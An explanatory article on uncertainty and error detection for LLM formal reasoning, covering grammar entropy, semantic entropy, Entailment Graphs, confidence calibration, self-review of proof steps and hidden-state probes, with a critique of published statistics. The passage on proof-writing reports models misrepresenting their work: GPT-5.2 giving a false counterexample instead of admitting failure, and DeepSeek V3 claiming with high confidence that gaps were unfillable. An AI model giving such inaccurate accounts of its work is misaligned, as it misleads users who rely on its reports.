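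It is unclear whether the published grammar can do this, because the paper doesn't print it. In the official SMT-LIB grammar, `=>` and `or` are ordinary names like `Wumpus`, so `(=> A B)` and `(or A B)` use the same rule for a name followed by some terms. If a parser recorded only those rules, its record would not show the change of connective, although it would show the extra brackets around `(not (Wumpus x))`.

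In their appendix, Ganguly and colleagues describe a more sensitive grammar. They expect it to distinguish an implication from its rewording, and calling Constantine a logician from calling him a philosopher. In their example of an error in meaning, "All engineers use LaTeX" is reversed into a rule that whoever uses LaTeX is an engineer. But the correct formula restricts the variable to engineers and has no implication, so the two formulas differ in shape, which makes this an easier test than a reversed implication that keeps the same shape.

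Programs can also differ in style but share the same mistake. The appendix prints four programs for a StrategyQA question, apparently about whether more people are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. One program requires at least 1,000,000 people for Genghis Khan and at most 500,000 for Caesar, while another sets the numbers to 16 and 1. But all four assert the comparison as a premise and then check whether the premises are consistent, so the solver would return `sat` for each whether or not the claim was true.

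The method could still work if models vary their harmless wording more when they are also more likely to get the meaning wrong. Ganguly and colleagues make roughly this argument. They say that a model that understands the logical relationships keeps producing the same likely sequences of rules, while one that misunderstands them produces unusual sequences. The worked example doesn't rule this out, so it has to be tested by experiment.

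### Strong results for o3-mini, weak ones for Gemini

The strongest published result comes from ProofWriter. Ganguly and colleagues excluded FOLIO from the grammar experiments because the models did not reliably produce sound programs for it. They also avoided combinations of model and dataset where the solver pipeline was close to random guessing, so these results don't cover the cases where users most need a warning. The table gives the AUROC of some of their 19 grammar statistics for predicting whether the solver's answer was wrong:

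| Statistic | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar entropy | 0.930 | 0.538 |
| Grammar perplexity | 0.919 | 0.593 |
| Average number of rules per symbol | 0.930 | 0.584 |
| Average length of a rule | 0.801 | 0.563 |
| Spectral radius | 0.747 | 0.501 |
| Number of rules | 0.511 | 0.555 |

For o3-mini, the average number of rules per symbol did as well as grammar entropy, even though this average reflects only how many different constructions appeared, not how often the programs used each one.

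For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the published error rate of 18.69% fits 37 errors in 198 questions, although the appendix gives 100 questions per dataset. With 37 errors, the margin of error is about 0.10, so grammar entropy could not be distinguished from chance. Rejecting the 45% of outputs with the highest grammar entropy lowered the error rate from 18.7% to 16.7%. On the full set of 500 ProofWriter questions, just flagging every "true" answer from this model's solver pipeline would give an AUROC of 0.54.

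Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because the structure of Gemini's programs is less related to their correctness. A simpler explanation is that o3-mini made so few errors that its score means very little.

### One error in 94 outputs

The appendix gives o3-mini's error rate before any abstention as 0.0106, which is 1/94. One wrong output and 93 right ones make 93 pairs for the AUROC. Suppose that 86 right outputs had lower grammar entropy, one was tied and six had higher. The wrong output would then rank about 88th from the most certain, and the two scores would be:

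> AUROC = 86.5 / 93 = 0.930
>
> AURC = (1/88 + 1/89 + … + 1/94) / 94 = 0.0008

Both agree with the published values. The other grammar statistics fit the same explanation. All 19 of their AUROC values for o3-mini are whole or half numbers divided by 93, as a single error requires. In 18 of the 19, the numerator ends in a half, so at least one right output was probably tied with the wrong one on nearly every statistic, which would leave those statistics unable to separate the two.

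There seems to have been only one error. This count is reconstructed from rounded figures, but it's hard to see how another count could produce all of them. A single error also explains how rejecting 10% of the outputs by grammar entropy could remove 100% of the errors.

One error in 94 questions is surprisingly few for this model. Its solver pipeline made 29 errors on about 500 ProofWriter questions, so it should make about five on 94 questions chosen at random. The researchers may have scored the majority answer from many programs, which would be right more often, or left out some difficult questions.

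They also seem to have scored different signals on slightly different questions. The results for agreement between o3-mini's direct answers are consistent with two errors in 101 questions. If those questions include the 94, the grammar statistics are missing for a second wrong output. Including that output could have put the AUROC of grammar entropy anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.97, depending on where the output ranked.

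Ganguly and colleagues also tried to predict when the solver's answer would differ from the model's direct answer. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, one grammar statistic had an AUROC of 0.968, and two combinations of signals had a perfect 1.000. These figures are consistent with only one disagreement among 94 outputs. In that case, a perfect score means that the combination ranked that one output as the most likely disagreement.

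### Choosing the direction afterwards

To use a statistic as an error signal, researchers must decide whether high or low values indicate an error. High grammar entropy might indicate one, but so might low entropy, if a model that keeps repeating one construction has missed something. Reversing the direction changes an AUROC of 0.2 to 0.8, so researchers have to choose the direction before they see which outputs are wrong, or choose it on one set of questions and test it on another.

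The published numbers suggest that this did not happen. None of the AUROC values is below 0.5, although many of the statistics have no obvious connection with errors. The average number of rules per symbol and the average probability of a rule give more direct evidence. Since the probabilities for each symbol add up to 1, the second statistic is the reciprocal of the first, so the two must rank the outputs in opposite orders. If both were scored in the same direction, an AUROC of 0.930 for one would mean 0.070 for the other. Both have a published AUROC of 0.930 for o3-mini, so at least one direction was set separately, perhaps after the results were known.

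This matters a lot when there is only one error. A useless signal is equally likely to put the wrong output at any rank, so it has about a 7% chance of an AUROC of at least 0.93. If either high or low values can count as the sign of an error, the chance doubles to about 15%. With five independent signals, the chance that at least one scores that well is more than half. Several of the 19 grammar statistics measure nearly the same thing, so they are not independent, but there are still many to choose from.

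If the researchers chose the better direction each time, useless signals would average about 0.75 for o3-mini, which had a single error. The 19 statistics averaged 0.754. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which had 37 errors, useless signals would average about 0.54, and the actual average was 0.548. Neither set of results provides much evidence that the statistics work, although an average can hide one good signal among many bad ones.

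The paper defines grammar perplexity as 2 raised to the grammar entropy, so the two measures should always rank outputs in the same order. Their AUROC values should therefore be identical, as they are for the spectral radius and a score derived from it. But the values for the two grammar measures differ slightly for o3-mini and by more for Gemini, at 0.593 and 0.538. The code must have computed at least one of these measures differently from the paper's definition.

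The abstract of the version Ganguly and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, still gives "AUROC>0.93" as the example of grammar entropy's success on logic. It also reports that combining signals reduces errors by 14% to 100%. The 100% probably refers to the same single error, because the combined signals reach that figure only on o3-mini's ProofWriter outputs among the tests against correct answers.

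The evidence for grammar entropy is stronger on StrategyQA, where it reached 0.71 for DeepSeek V3 on 100 questions with 37 errors, compared with 0.59 for token entropy on what was probably a larger set. It is therefore worth testing properly on deduction. Scoring o3-mini on all of the roughly 500 ProofWriter questions, with the direction fixed in advance, would give about 29 errors and a margin of error near 0.11, which is small enough to easily distinguish a score of 0.93 from chance.

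The test would take a fair amount of compute, as the method needs 100 programs per question where a token measure needs only one. Ganguly and colleagues describe the computational overhead as minimal, which is true of the parsing but not of the sampling. Anyone who has generated 100 programs can also run them all and compare the solver's answers. For the query "Max is bright", those answers would distinguish W → T from T → W, which the grammar counts can't do.

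## Agreement between sampled answers and formulas

A user who runs many programs for the same question can count how many of them lead to the same answer. Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer:

> SC = (1/K) Σ 1[aᵢ = â]

Here K is the number of samples, aᵢ is the answer from sample i, and â is the most common answer. The term 1[aᵢ = â] equals 1 if aᵢ matches â and 0 otherwise. The five earlier translations of "every wumpus is a tumpus" were W → T twice, ¬W ∨ T once, and the reversed rule T → W twice. For the query "Max is bright", the three correct translations lead to "false" and the two reversed ones to "unknown", so self-consistency is 0.6.

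It would also be 0.6 if the two reversed translations had somehow led to two different answers, even though the outputs would then vary more. Semantic entropy, computed over groups of outputs that mean the same thing, does register this difference:

> SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c) is the share of samples in group c. Five samples split into groups of three and two give 0.97 bits, while five split into groups of three, one and one give 1.37 bits. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in 2023 to detect made-up answers in free text, according to Acar and Goldweber's *Safe Autoformalization* (2026).

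### Deciding whether two formulas mean the same

In free text, another language model usually has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and it can get this wrong. For formulas that use the same symbols, a solver can often settle the matter. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes the standard test, which asks the solver whether the two formulas could ever differ in truth value:

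```
(assert (not (=
  (forall ((x Animal)) (=> (Wumpus x) (Tumpus x)))
  (forall ((x Animal)) (or (not (Wumpus x)) (Tumpus x))))))
(check-sat)     ; unsat
```

The result `unsat` means that no situation makes one formula true and the other false, so they are equivalent. If we replace the second formula with the reversed rule, the solver returns `sat` and can supply a counterexample, such as a world whose only animal is a tumpus but not a wumpus. In that world, every wumpus is a tumpus, but not every tumpus is a wumpus.

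The entropy of the five translations depends on what counts as the same:

| Outputs count as the same if they have | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The same text | 2, 1, 2 | 1.52 bits |
| Equivalent formulas | 3, 2 | 0.97 bits |
| The same answer to "Max is bright" | 3, 2 | 0.97 bits |
| The same answer to "Max is a wumpus" | 5 | 0 bits |

Grouping by meaning removes the entropy that came from harmless rewording. The remaining 0.97 bits come entirely from the reversed rule, which the counts of grammar rules could not detect.

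The last row shows that comparing answers can hide the disagreement about the rule. Comparing answers is enough if the user only wants that one label, but a user who plans to reuse the translation for other questions should compare the formulas.

No program can decide equivalence for every pair of first-order formulas, but programs can do so for some restricted fragments, including formulas that use only one-place predicates. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, the solver Z3 resolved every equivalence check in under a second. When a solver cannot decide a pair, the pipeline needs a rule for handling it, because counting undecided pairs as different raises the entropy and counting them as the same lowers it.

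### When samples use different names

The test works only if the samples share a vocabulary. If one program uses `Wumpus` and another uses `IsWumpus`, the solver treats them as unrelated predicates. Five correct translations with five sets of names would form five groups and have an entropy of 2.32 bits, the highest possible value for five samples.

Matching the names afterwards is risky. If two formulas count as the same whenever some renaming makes them equivalent, the reversed rule matches the correct one, because swapping `Wumpus` and `Tumpus` turns one into the other. All five translations would then be grouped together, and the entropy would be zero. Comparing whole programs is safer, because the premises "Max is a wumpus" and "no tumpus is bright" help determine which name is which. Renaming also can't match translations with different structures, such as one that uses a relation between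 students and exams and one that uses the single property "passed some exam".

A better solution is to set the vocabulary before sampling. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* uses a schema of declarations for each subject area, and Acar and Goldweber generate theirs from the published specifications of cloud resources. For a deduction question, a model could write the declarations once and use them in every translation. But any mistake in the vocabulary will affect every sample.

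The shared vocabulary also has to include background facts. In one of Acar and Goldweber's examples, the solver needs a formula stating that a security certificate is a kind of credential before it can compare formulas that require one or the other.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose a model writes the reversed rule with probability 0.2. Five samples will all miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and the user will then see perfect agreement. Rarer alternatives need many more samples:

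| Probability of the alternative | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |

Small samples also make the estimated entropy too low on average. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the true entropy is 0.72 bits, but the average estimate from five samples is 0.55 bits.

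*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* measured how much extra samples help in practice. It used three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions, none of them formal deduction. The researchers generated ten answers to each question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. These are the average AUROC values for self-consistency:

| Subject | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
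|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Science, engineering and related subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

Increasing the number of samples from two to five added about 0.06, and going from five to eight added another 0.02 to 0.03. Asking the model once for its confidence did slightly better than two samples in mathematics, scoring 0.713, and clearly better elsewhere.

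The mathematics average depends heavily on 60 competition problems, where self-consistency reached 0.90 with eight samples. On the two larger mathematics sets it reached 0.776 and 0.707.

For one model, gpt-oss-20b, self-consistency was much less informative with long reasoning than with short reasoning when both used the same number of tokens. This is possibly because the model generates and discards alternatives during long reasoning, so they never appear as different answers. If this also happens in deduction, agreement may become less useful as models reason for longer.

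### Redundant translation

Engineers who formalize written requirements rarely have a reference formula to compare against. They can instead translate each requirement several times and use a solver to look for differences. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this for medical devices with a system called VERIMED, which checks whether the formulas can all be true together and whether independently sampled translations agree.

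Bayless and colleagues (2025) also translate written specifications into SMT-LIB. According to *VERAFI* (2025), their system stores each rule both as a formal expression and in ordinary language. A person who can't read SMT-LIB could look for mistakes in the ordinary-language version.

Some disagreement comes from ambiguous wording. VERIMED's repeated translations exposed such ambiguity in the requirements, and *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) names it as a key challenge for this kind of translation. Semantic entropy can't distinguish an ambiguous sentence from a misread one, so the user has to find out how the formulas differ.

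### Entailment Graphs

Acar and Goldweber, who work at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use a solver to describe the disagreement. One of their examples is a rule that all methods in an API Gateway stage must have logging enabled. API Gateway is a service that receives requests for other programs. A stage is a deployed version of it, and the methods are the kinds of request it accepts.

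A model wrote ten formulas for the rule, and the solver found four groups of equivalent ones, with a semantic entropy of 1.85 bits. The two largest groups differ only on stages that have no methods:

| Formulas in the group | Meaning | A stage with no methods |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | If the stage has any methods, they all have logging | passes |
| 3 | The stage has at least one method, and they all have logging | fails |

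A majority vote would choose the larger group. But AWS treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation, so the winning formula would miss violations.

The stricter of the two formulas entails the looser one, and an Entailment Graph records this ordering. Each node is a group of equivalent formulas, and an edge runs from node u to node v if the formulas in u entail those in v but not vice versa.

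Two searches then compare the graph with the rule, which is still in English:

| Search | Starts at | Question at each edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | The strongest formulas | Do the extra situations that v allows, v ∧ ¬u, still satisfy the rule? | The sufficient frontier: the weakest formulas that guarantee the rule |
| Upward | The weakest formulas | Does the rule guarantee what u adds, v → u? | The necessary frontier: the strongest formulas that the rule guarantees |

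The solver builds the graph and computes the difference between neighbouring formulas. A language model answers the questions, because they concern the meaning of an English sentence. It answers each question five times, and the search moves along the edge only if a majority of the answers are "yes".

To see why these local questions are enough, suppose the downward search has already accepted u. Any situation that satisfies v either also satisfies u, and so meets the rule, or satisfies v ∧ ¬u. The model therefore only has to judge v ∧ ¬u.

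In the logging example, the downward search tests whether a stage with no methods satisfies the rule. The model answers no, so the search stays at the stricter formula. The upward search checks whether the rule guarantees at least one method. It doesn't, so the search stops at the looser formula.

What remains ambiguous is whatever the necessary frontier allows but the sufficient frontier does not:

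> residue = (necessary frontier) ∧ ¬(sufficient frontier) ∧ context

Here the residue is "the stage has no methods". This is far more useful to know than the entropy of 1.85 bits, because a person can resolve the residue by deciding whether such a stage should comply. If no situation can satisfy the residue, the context is enough to determine what the rule means.

The same set of formulas can have different frontiers in different contexts. Another rule requires all requests to a payment service to be authenticated. If the service must follow a card-industry standard that requires proof of authorization for payments, both searches end at the same formula, which requires a certificate and a signed payment token. If the context requires only two independent layers of security, a certificate is sufficient with either a token or a list of approved network addresses. The rule itself guarantees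 only the certificate, so the question left in the residue is whether some other second layer would be enough.

The choice of frontier depends on the formula's purpose. A company enforcing a rule needs a sufficient formula so that it permits nothing forbidden, while a customer relying on the rule needs a necessary one so as not to assume more than the rule guarantees.

If the model wrongly rejects a step during the downward search, the result is stricter than it needs to be but still safe. Acar and Goldweber prove that the result is safe if every accepted step is correct, however poor the original formulas are. Their proof can't establish that the model's judgments are correct, so the practical risk is that the model wrongly accepts a step.

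### Results on cloud security rules

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 AWS rules with Claude Opus 4.6. For 44 of them, all the sampled formulas were equivalent, so no selection was needed. An expert judged the selections for the other 20 against AWS's actual behaviour. In Universal Self-Consistency, one of the alternatives, a model receives all the formulas and is prompted to pick the one most consistent with the rest.

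| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over equivalent groups | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Majority vote was unsafe in 25% of these 20 cases and Universal Self-Consistency in 10%. The graph made no unsafe selections, but with so few cases its true rate could still be as high as about 14%, and its two-case lead over Universal Self-Consistency could easily be chance. Its advantage in exact matches, 18 to 10, is more convincing.

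The last row is an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its contribution. The researchers asked the model whether each formula guaranteed the rule by itself, instead of asking about the difference between two formulas. In three cases, it accepted a formula but rejected a stronger one that entailed it, which is logically inconsistent. In the six cases where it rejected every formula, a correct one was available. The model seems much better at judging a specific difference than at comparing a whole formula with a sentence.

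The researchers also checked the model's accepted steps against the expert's formulas. Of 30 steps, 22 were correct, one was wrong, and the solver couldn't decide seven because the relevant background facts were only in English. The wrong step did not affect the final selection.

A larger test added two altered versions of each rule. Of the resulting 192 statements, 152 had valid formulas that fell into more than one group. In 33 of those 152, two or more groups tied for largest. This set is not comparable with the first because the prompt asked for ten distinct formulas, which makes counting votes less meaningful.

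Majority vote chose a formula weaker than the sufficient frontier in 24% of these cases, and Universal Self-Consistency did so in 22%. These figures measure disagreement with the Entailment Graph, which passes its own test automatically. The test also can't penalize a formula for being too strict. Joining all ten formulas with "and" would always pass, even when the result rules out valid configurations.

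The researchers had the same model check the graph's own selections for unsafe ones, then inspected the 13 it flagged. They confirmed three in which the model had misjudged a step. In two of these, a rule required an encryption setting to be "ENABLED", but the selected formula also accepted "enabled", which AWS doesn't recognise as turning encryption on. In the third, the model read "(Node.js and Python only)" as limiting where the rule applied, so the formula allowed other programming languages.

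In the other ten flagged cases, none of the sampled formulas was strong enough, so the method should have reported that it had no safe formula. But the program doesn't check whether the strongest formulas guarantee the rule, so it returned one that was too weak. The safety rate is 98% if these ten count as abstentions and 91% if we score what the program returned. I'd use the 91% figure for the program as tested, although the missing check should be easy to add.

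Even 91% may be too high, because nobody inspected the selections that the model didn't flag. The model was also more lenient than the expert, accepting 75% of majority vote's choices in the 20-case study, compared with the expert's 44%.

### Mistakes that every sample shares

Agreement's main weakness is that it can't reveal a self-consistent error, where every sample contains the same mistake. If the model reverses the wumpus rule every time, an Entailment Graph will have only one formula to examine. Adding the missing check would allow the Entailment Graph method to reject that formula, but only if the model recognised its translation mistake during review.

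The AWS study leaves this problem open because its accuracy figures cover only the 20 rules with competing formulas. Suppose we treat any disagreement as a warning that the majority formula differs from the expert's. This signal would have an AUROC of 0.92 if the unanimous formulas for the other 44 rules were all correct, but only 0.77 if five of them were wrong.

More samples don't help much when a model repeats its errors. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, the AUROC of self-consistency for Qwen3-30B-A3B on grade-school mathematics rose from 0.57 with two samples to only 0.60 with eight. Wrong labels in the answer key may explain part of this.

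Samples can also agree on a correct answer even though some of them contain an invalid step, like the one about lempuses in the faulty proof about Max. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, present GraphEval, which compares the reasoning as well as the answers:

1. A model writes 20 answers to a question, each with three to six steps, and marks which earlier steps each one depends on.
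2. GPT-4o splits the steps into simple facts without changing the dependencies.
3. A program turns each answer into a graph of facts and measures the distance between every pair of graphs, based on their structure, the meaning of their facts and their conclusions.
4. The final score is 1 / (1 + average distance), so identical reasoning scores 1.

GraphEval also uses these distances to choose an answer, picking the reasoning most similar to the rest instead of taking a majority vote. Revalor and colleagues report that this preserves or improves accuracy for more capable models but lowers it for smaller ones. They attribute the drop to discarding lucky guesses.

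They tested the score with three models on five sets of questions about arithmetic, reading, general knowledge, medicine and science. They compared it with faithfulness, which they measured by showing the model more and more of its own reasoning. If the model could give its answer before seeing all the steps, they counted the reasoning as less faithful. The score correlated negatively with faithfulness in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set.

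Revalor and colleagues treat the score as a measure of uncertainty, so they count a negative correlation with faithfulness as a success. But the score rises when the reasoning paths are more alike, so their result means that more similar reasoning tended to be less faithful, the opposite of the usual assumption that agreement is a good sign. As an explanation, they suggest that models sometimes repeat the same flawed shortcut. Easy questions could produce the same pattern, because a model tends to solve them the same way each time and doesn't need every step to reach the answer.

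Unlike a proof checker, the faithfulness test also doesn't check whether the steps are valid. Comparing reasoning paths is therefore most useful for prose that a proof checker can't process, but a user would need some labelled examples to learn whether similar reasoning is a good or bad sign.

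## What models say about their own work, and what their hidden states show

Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that every sample repeats. But the model may report low confidence in its answer, or reject the faulty step when asked about it separately. If the model's weights are public, a user can also examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

### Asking for a confidence score

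The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence score along with its answer. A user can also show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the token "true". For example, given the premises about Max and the answer "unknown", the model might assign "true" a probability of 0.7. This gives a finer scale than a rating from 1 to 5, but it requires token probabilities, and only one of the five models Ganguly and colleagues tested supplied them. A model that tends to accept any proposed answer will also give wrong answers a high probability.

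Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested stated confidence on equational proofs, which turn one expression into another by replacing parts of it according to given equations. For instance, the equations f(a) = b and g(b) = c turn g(f(a)) into g(b) and then into c. Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed consecutive steps from each of 200 proofs, with a median of 11.5 steps removed. The model had to supply steps that closed the gap, or return an empty list if no steps could close it. An empty list was the right answer for only seven proofs.

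The model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. They had first asked for a number between 0 and 1, but the models used only a few values. The last column of this table, calculated from the accuracies, gives the ECE that each model would have had if it had given every answer the same, best-fitting rating:

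| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with one constant rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | above 0.4 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 15% | above 0.4 | 0.10 |
| o3-mini | 5% | above 0.4 | 0.00 |

The other models also had an ECE above 0.2. Mistral Magistral, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 did worst. Their stated confidence was usually 70 to 90 percentage points too high.

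Even the three best scores are no better than a constant rating would have achieved, so they don't show that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The accuracy at each rating is more informative. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the top rating of 5 is a useful sign that an answer is correct. When GPT-5.2 gave a 5, it was right about 95% of the time, compared with 61% overall. When Claude Opus 4.5 did, it was right at least 90% of the time, compared with 41% overall.

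When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an answer a 5, it was right 83% of the time, almost the same as its overall accuracy. Its ECE also equals its error at that rating, which suggests that it gave nearly every answer a 5. If so, its low ECE mostly reflects its high accuracy.

For almost all the models, confidence and accuracy differed most at ratings 4 and 5. DeepSeek V3 answered that 156 of the 200 gaps could not be filled. At most seven of those answers could be right, but its median confidence in them was 4, which stands for 75%. Its explanations often cited the complexity of the problem, but failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. A user would do better to ignore the rating and distrust every such answer from this model.

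A model's confidence ratings can be badly scaled and still rank right answers above wrong ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe confidence with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4 as basically noise, but an ECE that high doesn't prove this.

Models also differ in what they do when they can't find a proof. On a set of hard proof-writing problems, o3 sometimes wrote that it had deliberately left out the proof because the problem was too complex. On one problem, GPT-5.2 instead claimed that the goal did not follow from the premises and gave a false counterexample. A proof checker records both replies as syntax errors because neither contains a proof, but only o3's reply makes it clear to the user that the proof is missing. o3 is still a poor judge of difficulty. It wrote that one problem would need several hundred lines, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it in fewer than 50 steps.

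### Finding errors in a given proof

A user can give the model a finished argument and ask whether it contains a mistake, instead of asking for a rating. Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake (2024) to test this. The dataset contains reasoning written by a language model, with the first mistake labeled. The best models of the time often failed to find it.

Recent models do much better, at least on formal proofs of moderate length. One ProofGrid task has 300 proofs from an automated theorem prover, typically about 70 lines long and written in the format without named rules. The researchers spoiled 53 of the proofs, for example by negating the conclusion of a step, and used a solver to confirm that the altered step was wrong. The table treats a model's verdict as an error signal. The last two columns are calculated from rounded accuracies and could be off by about a point:

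| Model | Faulty proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | AUROC of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 96% | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 96% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 88% | 0.89 |
| o3 | 75% | 89% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 2% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 36% | 0.47 |

DeepSeek V3 rejected all 300 proofs, so it caught every faulty one, but its verdict cannot distinguish faulty proofs from valid ones. The probability it assigned to each verdict might still rank the proofs by how likely they are to be faulty.

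Finding the faulty step is harder than rejecting the proof. GPT-5.2 rejected 91% of the faulty proofs but identified the faulty step in only 64%. Claude Opus 4.5 also rejected 91% and identified the faulty step in 75%. The planted errors may be easier to notice than models' own mistakes, because a negated conclusion contradicts the argument around it.

### Steps that models write and then reject

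Arkoudas and Batzoglou also tested whether models recognise mistakes in their own proofs. They took the nine strongest models' answers to 300 hard proof-writing problems. From each proof with an invalid step, they picked one such step and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed, without showing it the rest of the proof.

GPT-5.2, for example, had derived A15 from "A16 or A15", which is wrong because A16 could be true and A15 false. When asked about this step alone, it gave that counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro had derived A4 from "if A4 then A10" and A10, and it also rejected the step afterwards.

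The nine models rejected all 928 of their invalid steps. They also rated how hard each error was to recognise, from 1 (trivial) to 5, and every model's average was below 2.

The Epistemic Stability Index (ESI) summarises how often a model's proofs conflict with its judgments of single steps:

> ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)

Here r is the share of proofs that contain a step the model rejects when given the step alone, and γ sets how strongly the index penalises small values of r. The researchers use γ = 5. The index is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every proof has one. For GPT-5.2, r is 58/300, or 0.193, and the ESI is 1 − log 1.967 / log 6, or 0.62.

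| Model | Proofs with a step that the model later rejected | Share of 300 | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

About 19% of GPT-5.2's proofs conflict with the model's own judgments. The paper puts the chance at nearly 40% because it treats the ESI as a probability, which is wrong because the ESI includes a logarithm. Correcting this error also reduces the number of models that contradict themselves in more than half of their proofs from five of the nine to two.

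A model that returned 300 empty proofs would also score a perfect 1 on the index, because an empty proof has no steps to reject. This probably raises o3's score. It made over three times as many syntax errors as logic errors on these problems, and many of the syntax errors occurred because it returned no proof.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models "know locally" but "forget globally". They attribute this partly to the design of language models, in which everything already in the text can affect each new step. A simpler explanation for some errors is that proofs often refer to formulas by name, and a model can mix the names up. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, may have confused `premise-16` with the similar `premise-15`. A question about a single step spells the formulas out, which prevents such mix-ups. But mix-ups can't explain the errors made when the proof spelled the formulas out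 too, such as deriving a contradiction from A6 and "not A7".

These results suggest that a model could detect errors by checking each step of its proof separately. A version of the ESI that covers only incorrect proofs is 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.38 for GPT-5.2. Reversing the formula gives the share of incorrect proofs that contain a step the model rejects, which is about 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.2. The other incorrect proofs fail for other reasons, such as bad syntax. If the models never rejected a valid step, flagging every proof with a rejected step would have an AUROC of about 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.70 for GPT-5.2.

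However, the models saw only their own invalid steps in this experiment, so it didn't measure how often they would reject valid ones. Even rare false alarms add up over a long proof. GPT-5.2's proofs averaged about 50 lines, and if it wrongly rejected 1% of valid steps, it would flag 39% of its correct proofs and the AUROC would fall to about 0.62.

A solver can check steps like these with certainty, so there is no reason to rely on the model to check formal proofs. Step-by-step questions could be more useful for reasoning in prose, but they work only if the model's mistakes are slips that it doesn't repeat. A model that consistently got a rule wrong would have a high ESI and approve its own errors.

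### How to train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's hidden states. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and the hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer passes on to the next. To train a probe that detects wrong answers, researchers:

1. Have the model solve many problems, and label each solution right or wrong.
2. Save the hidden states from chosen layers at chosen tokens of each solution.
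3. Set aside some of the problems, with all their solutions, for testing.
4. Train the classifier on the rest to predict the label from the saved numbers.
5. Measure its AUROC on the problems set aside.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how hidden states might help detect errors that every sample repeats. A small model gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every sample, but its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

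A probe can also score well by picking up something a user could see without it. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, a probe that measured only length would appear to detect errors. On JustLogic, a probe could also appear to detect errors by picking up that the model was about to answer "uncertain". A fair test therefore compares the probe with the best predictor that uses only the solution's text, its answer label and its length.

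*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. Differences in format accounted for the probe's accuracy, according to the summary in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026). Subjects such as Boolean logic and word problems also look different on the page, so a probe trained on a mixture of them could learn which subject has more errors.

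The text and the model's weights completely determine the hidden states, so the hidden states can't contain information that is missing from both. But the model's processing of the text may put the relevant information in a form that a small classifier can use.

### A probe on mathematics problems

Subhnil and colleagues tested probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. They collected about 144,000 solutions from each model to nearly 36,000 hard mathematics problems. These were not formal deduction problems, so the results may not carry over to tasks with explicit premises.

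Their main probe reads hidden states from two layers at each step of the solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. They compared it with a text classifier that uses 11 simple features, such as how often the solution backtracks, where the answer appears and how long the sentences are.

| Signal | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 8B |
|---|---|---|
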